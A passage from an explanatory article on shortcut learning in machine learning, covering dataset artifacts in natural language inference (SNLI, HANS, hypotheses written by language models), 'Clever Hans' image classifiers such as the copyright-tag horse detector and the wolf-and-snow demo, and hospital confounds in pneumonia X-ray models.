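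"Cat" is also rare, appearing in only about 1.3% of the contradictions in the training set, or roughly 2,400 sentences. In Poliak and colleagues' sample, answering "contradiction" for every hypothesis with "cat" would get 41 of 49 right, while guessing would get about 16. Those 25 extra correct answers would add only a quarter of a percentage point to accuracy on nearly 10,000 pairs, whereas the hypothesis-only classifiers score more than 30 points above guessing.

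Most of their advantage must come from other clues. "Sleeping" occurs 108 times in Poliak and colleagues' sample, and 88% of those hypotheses are contradictions. "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions. "Tall" suggests a neutral hypothesis, because captions often don't mention height, and "instrument" suggests an entailment, because workers replaced words like "guitar" with more general ones. Length is also a clue, as Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words or punctuation marks were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

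### Easy and hard examples

These figures all describe either the dataset or models that never received the premise. To study models that receive both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. They then trained three of the strongest NLI models of the time on the ordinary training data and tested them on both parts.

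| Model | All SNLI test examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

All three models scored more than 20 points lower on the hard examples than on the easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts, and they note that most of the models' correct answers were on easy examples. The second point is weak because easy examples make up 67% of the test set, so a model equally accurate on both parts would get 67% of its correct answers there. For DAM, the share is 73%.

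The gap between the two scores is better evidence, but the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons. For instance, some SNLI labels are doubtful. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs and disagreed with 7.3% of the labels. If neither the wording nor the premise points to the official label, both kinds of model are likely to get the example wrong, and it counts as hard.

The split between easy and hard examples can also favour a different shortcut. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 276 easy and 285 hard examples. One method, which ranked the hypotheses by how many words and phrases they shared with the premise, did better on the hard examples than on the easy ones. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model further trained for NLI, did considerably worse on the hard ones. So did a method that turned the premise into a picture and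 had GPT-4o judge the hypotheses against it, although nobody had trained GPT-4o specifically for this test. Either GPT-4o had picked up similar clues elsewhere or the hard examples are inherently harder.

The same table is evidence against the claim that the models ignore the premise. The hard examples are the ones the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, and random guessing would get about a third of them right. The three models got about 70% right, so they must have used the premise for many of them.

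Deleting the easy examples from the training data would not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave only neutral and entailment examples with that word, so it would become a clue to those labels instead. The easy examples also contain things a model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the artifacts across the labels, much as Goyal and colleagues did with pairs of photographs.

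### Clues that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier can find only clues in the hypothesis. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, argue that when such a classifier fails, the dataset may still contain easy clues. They demonstrated this by adding one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two letters together gave the label.

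| Letter in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each letter occurs once with each label, so one letter alone doesn't help a model predict the label, but a model that sees both letters can get every answer right without reading the sentences. If the examples consist only of these letters, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis or only the premise can do no better than chance.

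Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. They gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis and only one word from the premise, its last noun. Accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, which means the classifier solved 15% of the examples it had failed with the hypothesis alone. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", probably because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it.

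Feng and colleagues consider the extra word an artifact because it is useless to a person. That description fits "camera" well, but not every noun. If a premise ends in "dog" and the hypothesis is about a cat, a careful reader would check the last noun. Part of the 4.5-point gain may therefore come from proper use of the premise.

The argument limits what we can conclude from the hard examples, because they are free only of the clues that one classifier found. It doesn't weaken the original finding, since a high score from the hypothesis alone still shows that the hypotheses contain a lot of information about the label.

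### Changing the premise

As with images, a good score from part of the input doesn't show that a model ignores the rest when given the full input. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) makes this point about NLI.

They tested whether a model given both sentences uses the premise by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise so that a different label became correct. In one pair, the premise was that a girl was walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis was that she was riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carried her through the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only classifier or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. One researcher made the changes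 by hand, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answer.

The model was RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data. It scored 91% on the standard test with both sentences and 70% when trained on hypotheses alone. The table shows its accuracy on the changed pairs, with 50 pairs in each cell.

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
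| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On average, RoBERTa labelled 73% of the changed pairs correctly. A model that ignored the premise would have given the same answer as for the original pair and usually been wrong, so RoBERTa must have used the premise. The 90% figure is the most relevant to "cat", because those hypotheses had wording typical of contradictions and RoBERTa still correctly labelled them as true. However, Srikanth and Rudinger did not select sentences about cats.

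The title of their paper claims more than this result supports. Accuracy was 18 points lower than on the standard test, and only 42% on pairs changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger write that the model overcomes artifacts in many cases but not all, and they attribute some of its confident errors to strong artifacts. The rewritten premises may also have been harder, and the two researchers did not always agree on the labels. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from artifacts without a comparison set of premises that were rewritten to the same degree but kept their original labels.

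*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later extended the test to more tasks, datasets and ways of using models. Models given the full input sometimes still relied on clues in one part of it, depending on the task and the data.

Román Jaimes made the test stricter by requiring the right answer both before and after the premise was changed, as in the test with edited clip art. He chose hypotheses containing the phrases most strongly tied to a label and had language models rewrite the premises. His method ranks "a cat" and "cat is" among the top 15 phrases for contradiction in the training set. ELECTRA-Small got both answers right for 63.5% of these before-and-after pairs. After further training on a mixture of such pairs and ordinary examples, it got both right for 81.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary SNLI was 88.4%, one point below the original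 model's. As with MCB and the balanced photographs, the improvement suggests that the original training data had led the model to use the premise less well than it could.

He also argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% (the score from the hypothesis alone) probably comes from spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, for the reason Srikanth and Rudinger give.

### Sentences that share all their words

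Gururangan and colleagues also found that in 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. Workers had apparently written many true sentences by leaving words out of the caption. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this pattern, because doing so requires comparing the two sentences.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out whether models that receive both sentences use this kind of overlap. They tested models trained on MultiNLI for three rules, each a special case of the one before. The last column shows how many MultiNLI training examples each rule gets right and wrong.

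| The rule answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts | Right / wrong in MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

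The first rule is right for 89% of the training examples it applies to. About half of its 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate negation rule for these and still keep the overlap rule.

HANS consists of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in exactly half of the pairs. The researchers counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as one answer, so random guessing would score 50%.

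In tests, BERT and three older models almost always answered "entailment". They were right on nearly every pair where the hypothesis followed from the premise, but in most cases scored below 10% where it didn't. Like the below-chance scores on VQA-CP, these low scores are hard to explain by difficulty alone.

Paid online workers averaged 76% on the test and were almost equally accurate whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. The sentences were harder than those in MultiNLI, but the workers didn't make the one-sided errors that the models made.

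BERT did better than the older models on some kinds of sentence. It was right 49% of the time when the premise only stated a condition, as in "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", and the hypothesis was that the doctor resigned. But it scored 0% when the two sentences only swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". For these pairs, BERT failed to account for who did what to whom, which determines the right answer. It still used the premise, which it needs to tell whether the words match.

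BERT could probably tell the two people apart, since earlier work had found that it does well on tasks that require distinguishing a verb's subject from its object. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failures mostly to the training data. To check, they added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same (84.4%, compared with 84.1% before). One of the older models still failed on some kinds of sentence because its design ignores word order.

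The added pairs came from the same templates as the test, so the models might only have memorised the templates. When the researchers left some templates out of the training data, BERT did well on some of the missing types but got 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow. The remaining training pairs included passive sentences whose hypothesis did not follow, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another.

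HANS is direct evidence that full models use word overlap as a shortcut, but not that they use "cat" as one. The Gururangan and Poliak studies did not test whether a full model's answer depends on "cat". A researcher could test this by replacing "cat" with another animal that the premise also rules out, such as "horse", and checking whether the model becomes less confident that the pair is a contradiction.

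### Sentences written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write training examples, which is faster and cheaper than paying people. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received, and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. Their earlier paper, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), lists the results.

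| Who wrote the hypotheses | BERT's accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7b | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama-2 70b | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

The label was far easier to predict from the language models' hypotheses than from the workers'. GPT-4's labels were also the most accurate. Checking each example's label would not have exposed the problem, because every label can be correct even when some words appear mostly with one label.

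GPT-4's most common contradiction was that someone was swimming in a pool, a phrase it used more than 10,000 times. The word "swimming" appears 16,281 times in its hypotheses, and 92% of those uses are in contradictions. If each of the uses in contradictions is in a separate sentence, about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming.

"Cat" also predicts contradiction in hypotheses written by GPT-4 and Llama. It occurs 1,875 times in GPT-4's and 1,973 times in Llama's, and about 90% of those sentences are contradictions. They make up roughly 4% of each model's contradictions, three times the share in the workers' sentences. "Cat" isn't among the ten most frequent clues to a contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses.

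Like the workers, the language models may have used "cat" because it is an obvious alternative to a dog. They may also have learned it from SNLI, which is public and could have been in their training data. Proebsting and Poliak found that the models' hypotheses shared few words with the workers' hypotheses for the same captions, and a manual check of thousands of examples suggested that they weren't paraphrases either. The models therefore probably didn't copy whole sentences, but they could still have learned the workers' general habits. A classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on the workers' own, so the two sets must share many clues.

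Some clues came from the instructions. Llama often used "someone" and "catch" in neutral sentences, and both words appear in the example neutral sentence it was given. The SNLI workers may have picked up "animals" and "outdoors" from their instructions in the same way.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Large language models answer many kinds of question, so a correlation in their training data may link the form of a request to its subject rather than a word to a label. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. Their main example is "Where is Paris located?", which a model should answer with "France". They report that a model also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

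For a controlled test, they trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on facts from Wikipedia, each consisting of two names such as Paris and France. Facts about countries all had one sentence pattern, facts about genres had another, and so on. The models had to supply the second name. The researchers then tested them with altered wording and with the pattern from another type of fact. These are the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

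| Wording | Usual pattern for this type of fact | Pattern from another type |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same kind | 13% | 24% |
| Same meaning, different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model depended on the pattern, since switching to a different pattern cut its accuracy by more than half. It also paid little attention to some of the words, because it did as well with opposites as with synonyms. But random words lowered its accuracy to 13%, so the pattern alone was not enough. The nonsense question about Paris is therefore not typical of this experiment.

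Using the sentence pattern was also a reasonable way to do the task, given the training data. To avoid hints about the subject, the researchers had made every sentence state only that one thing was related to another. Many things are related to Paris, and the pattern was the main clue to which kind the model should name. In SNLI, by contrast, the premise always provides a better clue than "cat".

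Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, using instructions for several tasks, including one based on SNLI. They replaced words in the instructions with synonyms and, for each example, compared patterns they classed as familiar with ones they classed as unfamiliar. On the SNLI task, OLMo-2-7B got 61% right with familiar patterns and 46% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o fell from 44% to 21%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 84% to 81%. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have trained on this data.

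How the researchers classified the patterns also weakens the comparison. They didn't know which patterns each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. A model that gets an example right with one wording will probably still get it right when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever it saw in training. Any model that is sensitive to wording would therefore tend to score higher on the "familiar" patterns, even if it had never learned to connect a pattern with a subject. The controlled experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers chose its patterns themselves. They did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering.

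## Recognising objects by copyright tags, snow and pasture

Classifiers that name the object in a photograph can also learn shortcuts. The best-known examples are a horse detector that relied on a copyright tag, a wolf detector that relied on snow, and a program that failed to recognise cows on a beach. In each case, the original papers report something different from the story often retold, of an accident with a deep neural network.

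### Two horse detectors with nearly the same score

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs for detecting 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) tested two classifiers on it, a deep neural network and one based on an older technique called Fisher vectors. The older technique describes many small patches of a picture, compares each with 256 typical patches learned from the training photographs, and averages the comparisons into one long list of numbers. A simple linear classifier then turns the list into a score for each kind of object.

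The table gives each classifier's average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't. The last two columns describe what the researchers found when they traced the scores back to the pictures.

| Object | Fisher vectors | Deep network | Fisher vectors relied mostly on | The network relied mostly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | A copyright tag, where there was one | The horse and rider |
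| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water | The boat |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | The texture of the wool | The sheep's outline |
| Average of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% | | |

The older classifier nearly matched the network on horses but fell 12 points behind on average, so horses looked like one of its strengths. The scores didn't show that the two were using different parts of the picture.

### Passing a score back to the pixels

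Bach and colleagues traced the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's output among the pixels of the picture. This produces an attribution map that highlights the pixels credited with the decision.

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each unit in a layer adds up contributions from the layer before. LRP goes through the layers in reverse. It starts with the output score and splits each unit's score among its inputs, in proportion to what each one contributed:

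R(i) = the sum, over all units j that i feeds into, of [ z(i, j) / Z(j) ] × R(j)

Here R(j) is the score that unit j passes back, z(i, j) is what input i contributed to unit j, and Z(j) is the total of all its inputs' contributions. For example, if a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Each unit passes back its whole score, so the pixels' scores add up to the classifier's output. A negative score means that the pixel counted against the answer.

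In practice the formula needs a correction, because contributions can nearly cancel. If two inputs contributed 3 and −2.9, the total is only 0.1, and they would receive 30 and −29 times the unit's score. Bach and colleagues therefore added a constant to the denominator for the Fisher-vector classifier. This gave more useful maps, but the pixels' scores no longer added up exactly to the classifier's score. They also had to extend the method, because this classifier isn't a neural network. The extended method passes the score back to the long list of numbers and then to the patches. It spreads each patch's share evenly over the pixels the patch covers, which makes the maps blurrier than the network's.

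As a check, they replaced parts of the pictures with noise. The Fisher-vector classifier's score fell faster when they started with the parts the map rated highest than when they chose parts at random.

### The tag in the corner

For one picture of a horse, the map attributed the Fisher-vector classifier's decision almost entirely to the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and these came from the same horse-themed website. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags in the eight years the collection had been in use.

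The invented example of boats and water has a real counterpart. The map for boats shows that the Fisher-vector classifier relied mostly on the water at the bottom of the picture, and some boats even counted against the answer "boat" because they covered the water. In a follow-up, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, largely the same team (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) tested both classifiers on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The network still treated the outline of the wreck as evidence of a boat, while the Fisher-vector classifier classified the picture as "aeroplane".

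An attribution map only divides up a score, so editing the pictures gives stronger evidence about the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher-vector classifier classified the car as a horse only after they pasted the tag into the corner, so the meadow alone was not enough to cause the error.

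The pattern in these individual pictures also holds across the test set. The Fisher-vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it. The tag made little difference to the share the network found.

The older classifier, not the deep network, used the tag. Retellings that describe a deep network relying on a watermark confuse the two models.

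The Fisher-vector classifier detected more than copyright tags. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so a detector of tags alone could not have come near 80% average precision. The classifier also responded to horses with riders and to the hurdles at riding competitions. For the tagged pictures, however, it relied too little on the horse to classify them correctly without the tag.

### Why only one of them used it

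Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The Fisher-vector classifier describes eight areas of the picture separately, including each quarter, so a clue that always appears in the same corner gets its own set of numbers and is easy to pick out. PASCAL VOC is also small and not very varied. The network had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses, so it could recognise horse-like animals before it saw any of the tagged pictures.

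The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the classifiers differed in both design and earlier training. Their final training data also differed, since the Fisher-vector classifier was trained on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and the network on the 2012 edition. If tags were rarer among the horse images in the 2012 edition, using them would have reduced the network's training error less.

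### Sorting the maps into groups

Looking at attribution maps one by one is impractical for thousands of pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person only has to look at a few from each group.

The researchers computed a map for every picture of a horse, shrank the maps to 20 by 20 squares, and linked each map to the few most similar to it. In the resulting network, a group of maps linked to each other but hardly to the rest suggests a separate way of recognising horses.

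To count such sets, the method uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

L = D − W

where W has a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D lists how many links each map has. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of sets with no links between them. Real sets usually have a few links between them, so the researchers looked for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump. (They used a rescaled version of L, which makes it easier to compare kinds of object with different numbers of pictures.)

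For the Fisher-vector classifier, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth, and the maps fell into four groups. One group showed horses with riders and another showed hurdles. The other two showed the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. For the deep network, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests that the network recognised horses in only one way.

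The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting maps by hand, so its reappearance shows that the method can recover a known shortcut. A person still had to look at the groups and recognise the bright corner as a copyright tag, although the researchers describe the result as needing no human interaction.

The method also revealed a new problem, this time in the deep network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had extended the shorter side of each training photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the space differently changed its output strongly. The team had missed the problem when they inspected the maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand.

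The blue strips come from neither the world nor the photographers. The researchers introduced the correlation themselves when they prepared the pictures for training.

### Clever Hans

Lapuschkin and colleagues call such classifiers "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof the right number of times. His owner, the teacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to calculate, and a commission of 13 people found no trickery.

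In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner. The questioner's face and posture tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped tapping at this signal. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He also failed if the questioner didn't know the answer.

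Pfungst's test is equivalent to cutting the tag out of the picture. He never managed the equivalent of pasting the tag onto a picture of a car, which would have meant giving Hans the signal at the wrong moment and reliably getting a wrong answer.

In machine learning, a Clever Hans effect means roughly the same as a shortcut, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the two as equivalent. The name can mislead, because Hans could apparently do no arithmetic, while the Fisher-vector classifier recognised many horses in images without a copyright tag.

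### Wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately built a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They wanted to know whether people would notice that the classifier was bad, and whether an explanation of its decisions would help.

The wolf-and-husky classifier was trained on only 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It was a logistic regression, a simple linear method, and its inputs came from an early layer of Google's pre-trained Inception network. Early layers mostly register simple patterns such as edges and colours. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. This result is unsurprising given the training photographs and inputs.

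The explanations came from a method that the same paper introduced, called LIME. It divides a picture into patches, makes many copies with some of the patches hidden, and records the classifier's output for each copy. Then it fits a simple formula to the results:

output ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each z is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so a large weight w means showing the patch raises the output. The explanation is the set of patches with the largest weights. It applies only to that picture, because the formula has to match the classifier only on altered copies of the picture. Unlike LRP, LIME needs no access to the classifier's internal workings.

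The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier had called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it made its decisions. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

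| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway. The test was also easy for an explanation method, because the classifier used almost nothing but snow, and snow is easy to recognise in a picture. The experiment did not test whether such methods help people find a shortcut that nobody planted.

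Retellings of the wolf classifier story usually omit that its makers built in the fault deliberately. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web essay about a similar story, quotes a 2017 article in which a neural network meant to distinguish dogs from wolves learned to distinguish snow from grass by mistake. Lapuschkin and colleagues also leave out that the fault was deliberate when they cite the classifier as another example of a model learning an artifact.

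The same paper also reports a less often cited case in which the spurious correlation was accidental. A standard classifier was trained to tell whether a message came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It got 94.0% right on test messages from the same source, helped by authors' names and other information in the message headers. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, it got only 57.3% right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words from the training data, a new classifier scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by the original test scores would have favoured the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

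### Cows on the beach and animals at new locations

The first figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-labelling service, gave them. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service put "cow" first, with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third photograph, also by the water, it gave "mammal" but not "cow".

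These photographs illustrate the problem well, but they provide very little evidence of its size, because there are only three and they differ in much more than the background. The figure also shows only the service's top five labels, so "cow" may have come sixth.

The paper's measurements are based on photographs from camera traps, which biologists fix in one place to record passing animals. Heat or movement triggers the camera, so no photographer decides what to include, and the background stays nearly the same from one picture to the next. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 photographs from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 labels such as bobcat, coyote and bird.

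Each location had its own mix of animals. If one camera photographs mostly opossums, the rocks and bushes in front of it predict "opossum". The researchers trained Inception-v3, a later version of the network in the wolf experiment, on photographs from ten locations. They tested it on photographs taken at the same locations on other days, and on photographs from nine new locations. The table shows the share of photographs the network mislabelled.

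| Input to the network | Same locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal cut out with a rectangular frame | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The network made more than twice as many errors at new locations. Both test sets had the same species in similar overall proportions, so Beery and colleagues think a different mix of animals is unlikely to explain the difference.

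One would expect this result if the network had partly learned to recognise places. Cropping out most of the background halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the network still made 2.4 times as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones. The rectangular crops still contain some background, and locations also differ in lighting, camera type, and the distance and angle at which animals pass. The researchers didn't move the same animal to a new background, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the waterbirds, so their results don't show how much each of these differences matters.

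More photographs from the same places hardly helped. In a separate set of runs with cropped animals, training on all the photographs from each training location instead of a quarter of them raised the network's accuracy at new locations from 80.6% to 83.4%.

At locations it had never seen, the network still labelled 59% of the whole photographs and over 80% of the cropped ones correctly, which would be hard to do without using the animals' appearance. Beery and colleagues also trained networks to find the animals without naming them. These lost much less at new locations, with average precision falling from about 77% to about 71%. The difference nearly disappeared when the networks could use the whole series of pictures that a camera takes each time something triggers it.

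Beery and colleagues' figures are for networks from 2018, and are weak evidence of how well today's image models would do. Researchers still use the photographs for this kind of test. *WildIng* (2026) uses them together with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to study how well models perform when the region changes.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

In a much older story, an army wanted a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on the test pictures and then failed in use, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without were taken on sunny ones. People tell this as a real event, but nobody has found a record of it.

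*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which contradict each other. These are five of them.

| Year of the version | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned instead | How the mistake came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Real tanks and plywood ones | Clouds | It failed on a third set of pictures |
| 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny or grey weather | It failed at a demonstration for the military |
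| 2008 | Forest with and without tanks | Cloudy or sunny weather | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
| 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | How dark the film was | The researchers noticed a few hours later |
| 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | The angle of the shadows | It answered "tank" when the tank was completely hidden |

Four of the five tellers warned that the story might not be true. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who told it in 2011, did not. In the same interview, he described a friend in Italy whose early neural network could tell chorales by Bach from those by music students. Minsky said he looked through the scores and saw that the notes in one of the lower corners were enough to tell the two apart. That would be similar to the copyright tag, but this account too relies on one man's memory decades later.

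People have doubted the tank story since it first appeared in print. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 article that calls it a "legend" and places it in the early days of neural networks.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the tank story to a probable origin in the 1960s. At a conference, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin seems to have asked whether an early network for detecting tanks might have learned something else about the photographs. The military then classified the research, and nobody followed up on the question. According to the essay, the researchers had assembled their training pictures in a way that avoided the problem. If that is right, people later retold Fredkin's question as a story about a failed experiment.

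The essay recommends replacing the story with real examples of biased datasets. The copyright tag illustrates the same problem, and the researchers who found it published the pictures, the scores and the edits.

### Models trained without labels

The horse, wolf and camera-trap classifiers all learned from labelled pictures. In unsupervised learning, a model has to find structure in the data without labels. It can't learn to link a tag with the word "horse", but it can still come to depend on the wrong part of a picture.

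*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports this problem in anomaly detection models, which learn what normal examples look like and flag unusual ones. The researchers compared attribution maps with images in which people had marked the abnormal pixels by hand. Every model they studied relied on the wrong pixels in at least some cases, each in a different way. Combining several models reduced the problem and gave better results.

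Kauffmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, extended the finding using explanation methods based on LRP and reported that such effects are widespread in unsupervised models. They are particularly concerned because developers build many other systems on these models. If a model has learned to represent pictures mainly by an irrelevant feature, a classifier built on it may inherit the fault even when the classifier's own labelled data are clean. Earlier training on ImageNet probably helped the deep network ignore the copyright tag, but earlier training can also introduce shortcuts.

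## Detecting disease from the hospital's marks on an X-ray

When technicians take an X-ray, they place a small metal token near the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The tokens often differ between hospitals, so they can show where a picture came from, as the copyright tag did for the horse pictures. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied whether networks that detect pneumonia use such clues. The team collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

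| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

They trained the same type of network on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept all the Indiana X-rays for testing. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

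| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital system each scored lower at the other, by 0.055 and 0.085. Their scores at Indiana were not significantly lower than where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

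The network trained on X-rays from both hospital systems scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two parts separately. Combining the test sets can't make the network better at reading lungs, so the higher score must come from ranking Mount Sinai's X-rays above the NIH's.

The same network's score fell to 0.815 at Indiana, still the best of the three scores there. So pooling the data inflated the score at the training hospitals, with no sign that it lowered performance elsewhere.

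### Why knowing the hospital helps

In an invented example, hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 340 cases of pneumonia among those from A and 10 among those from B. A program ignores the lungs and gives every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low score.

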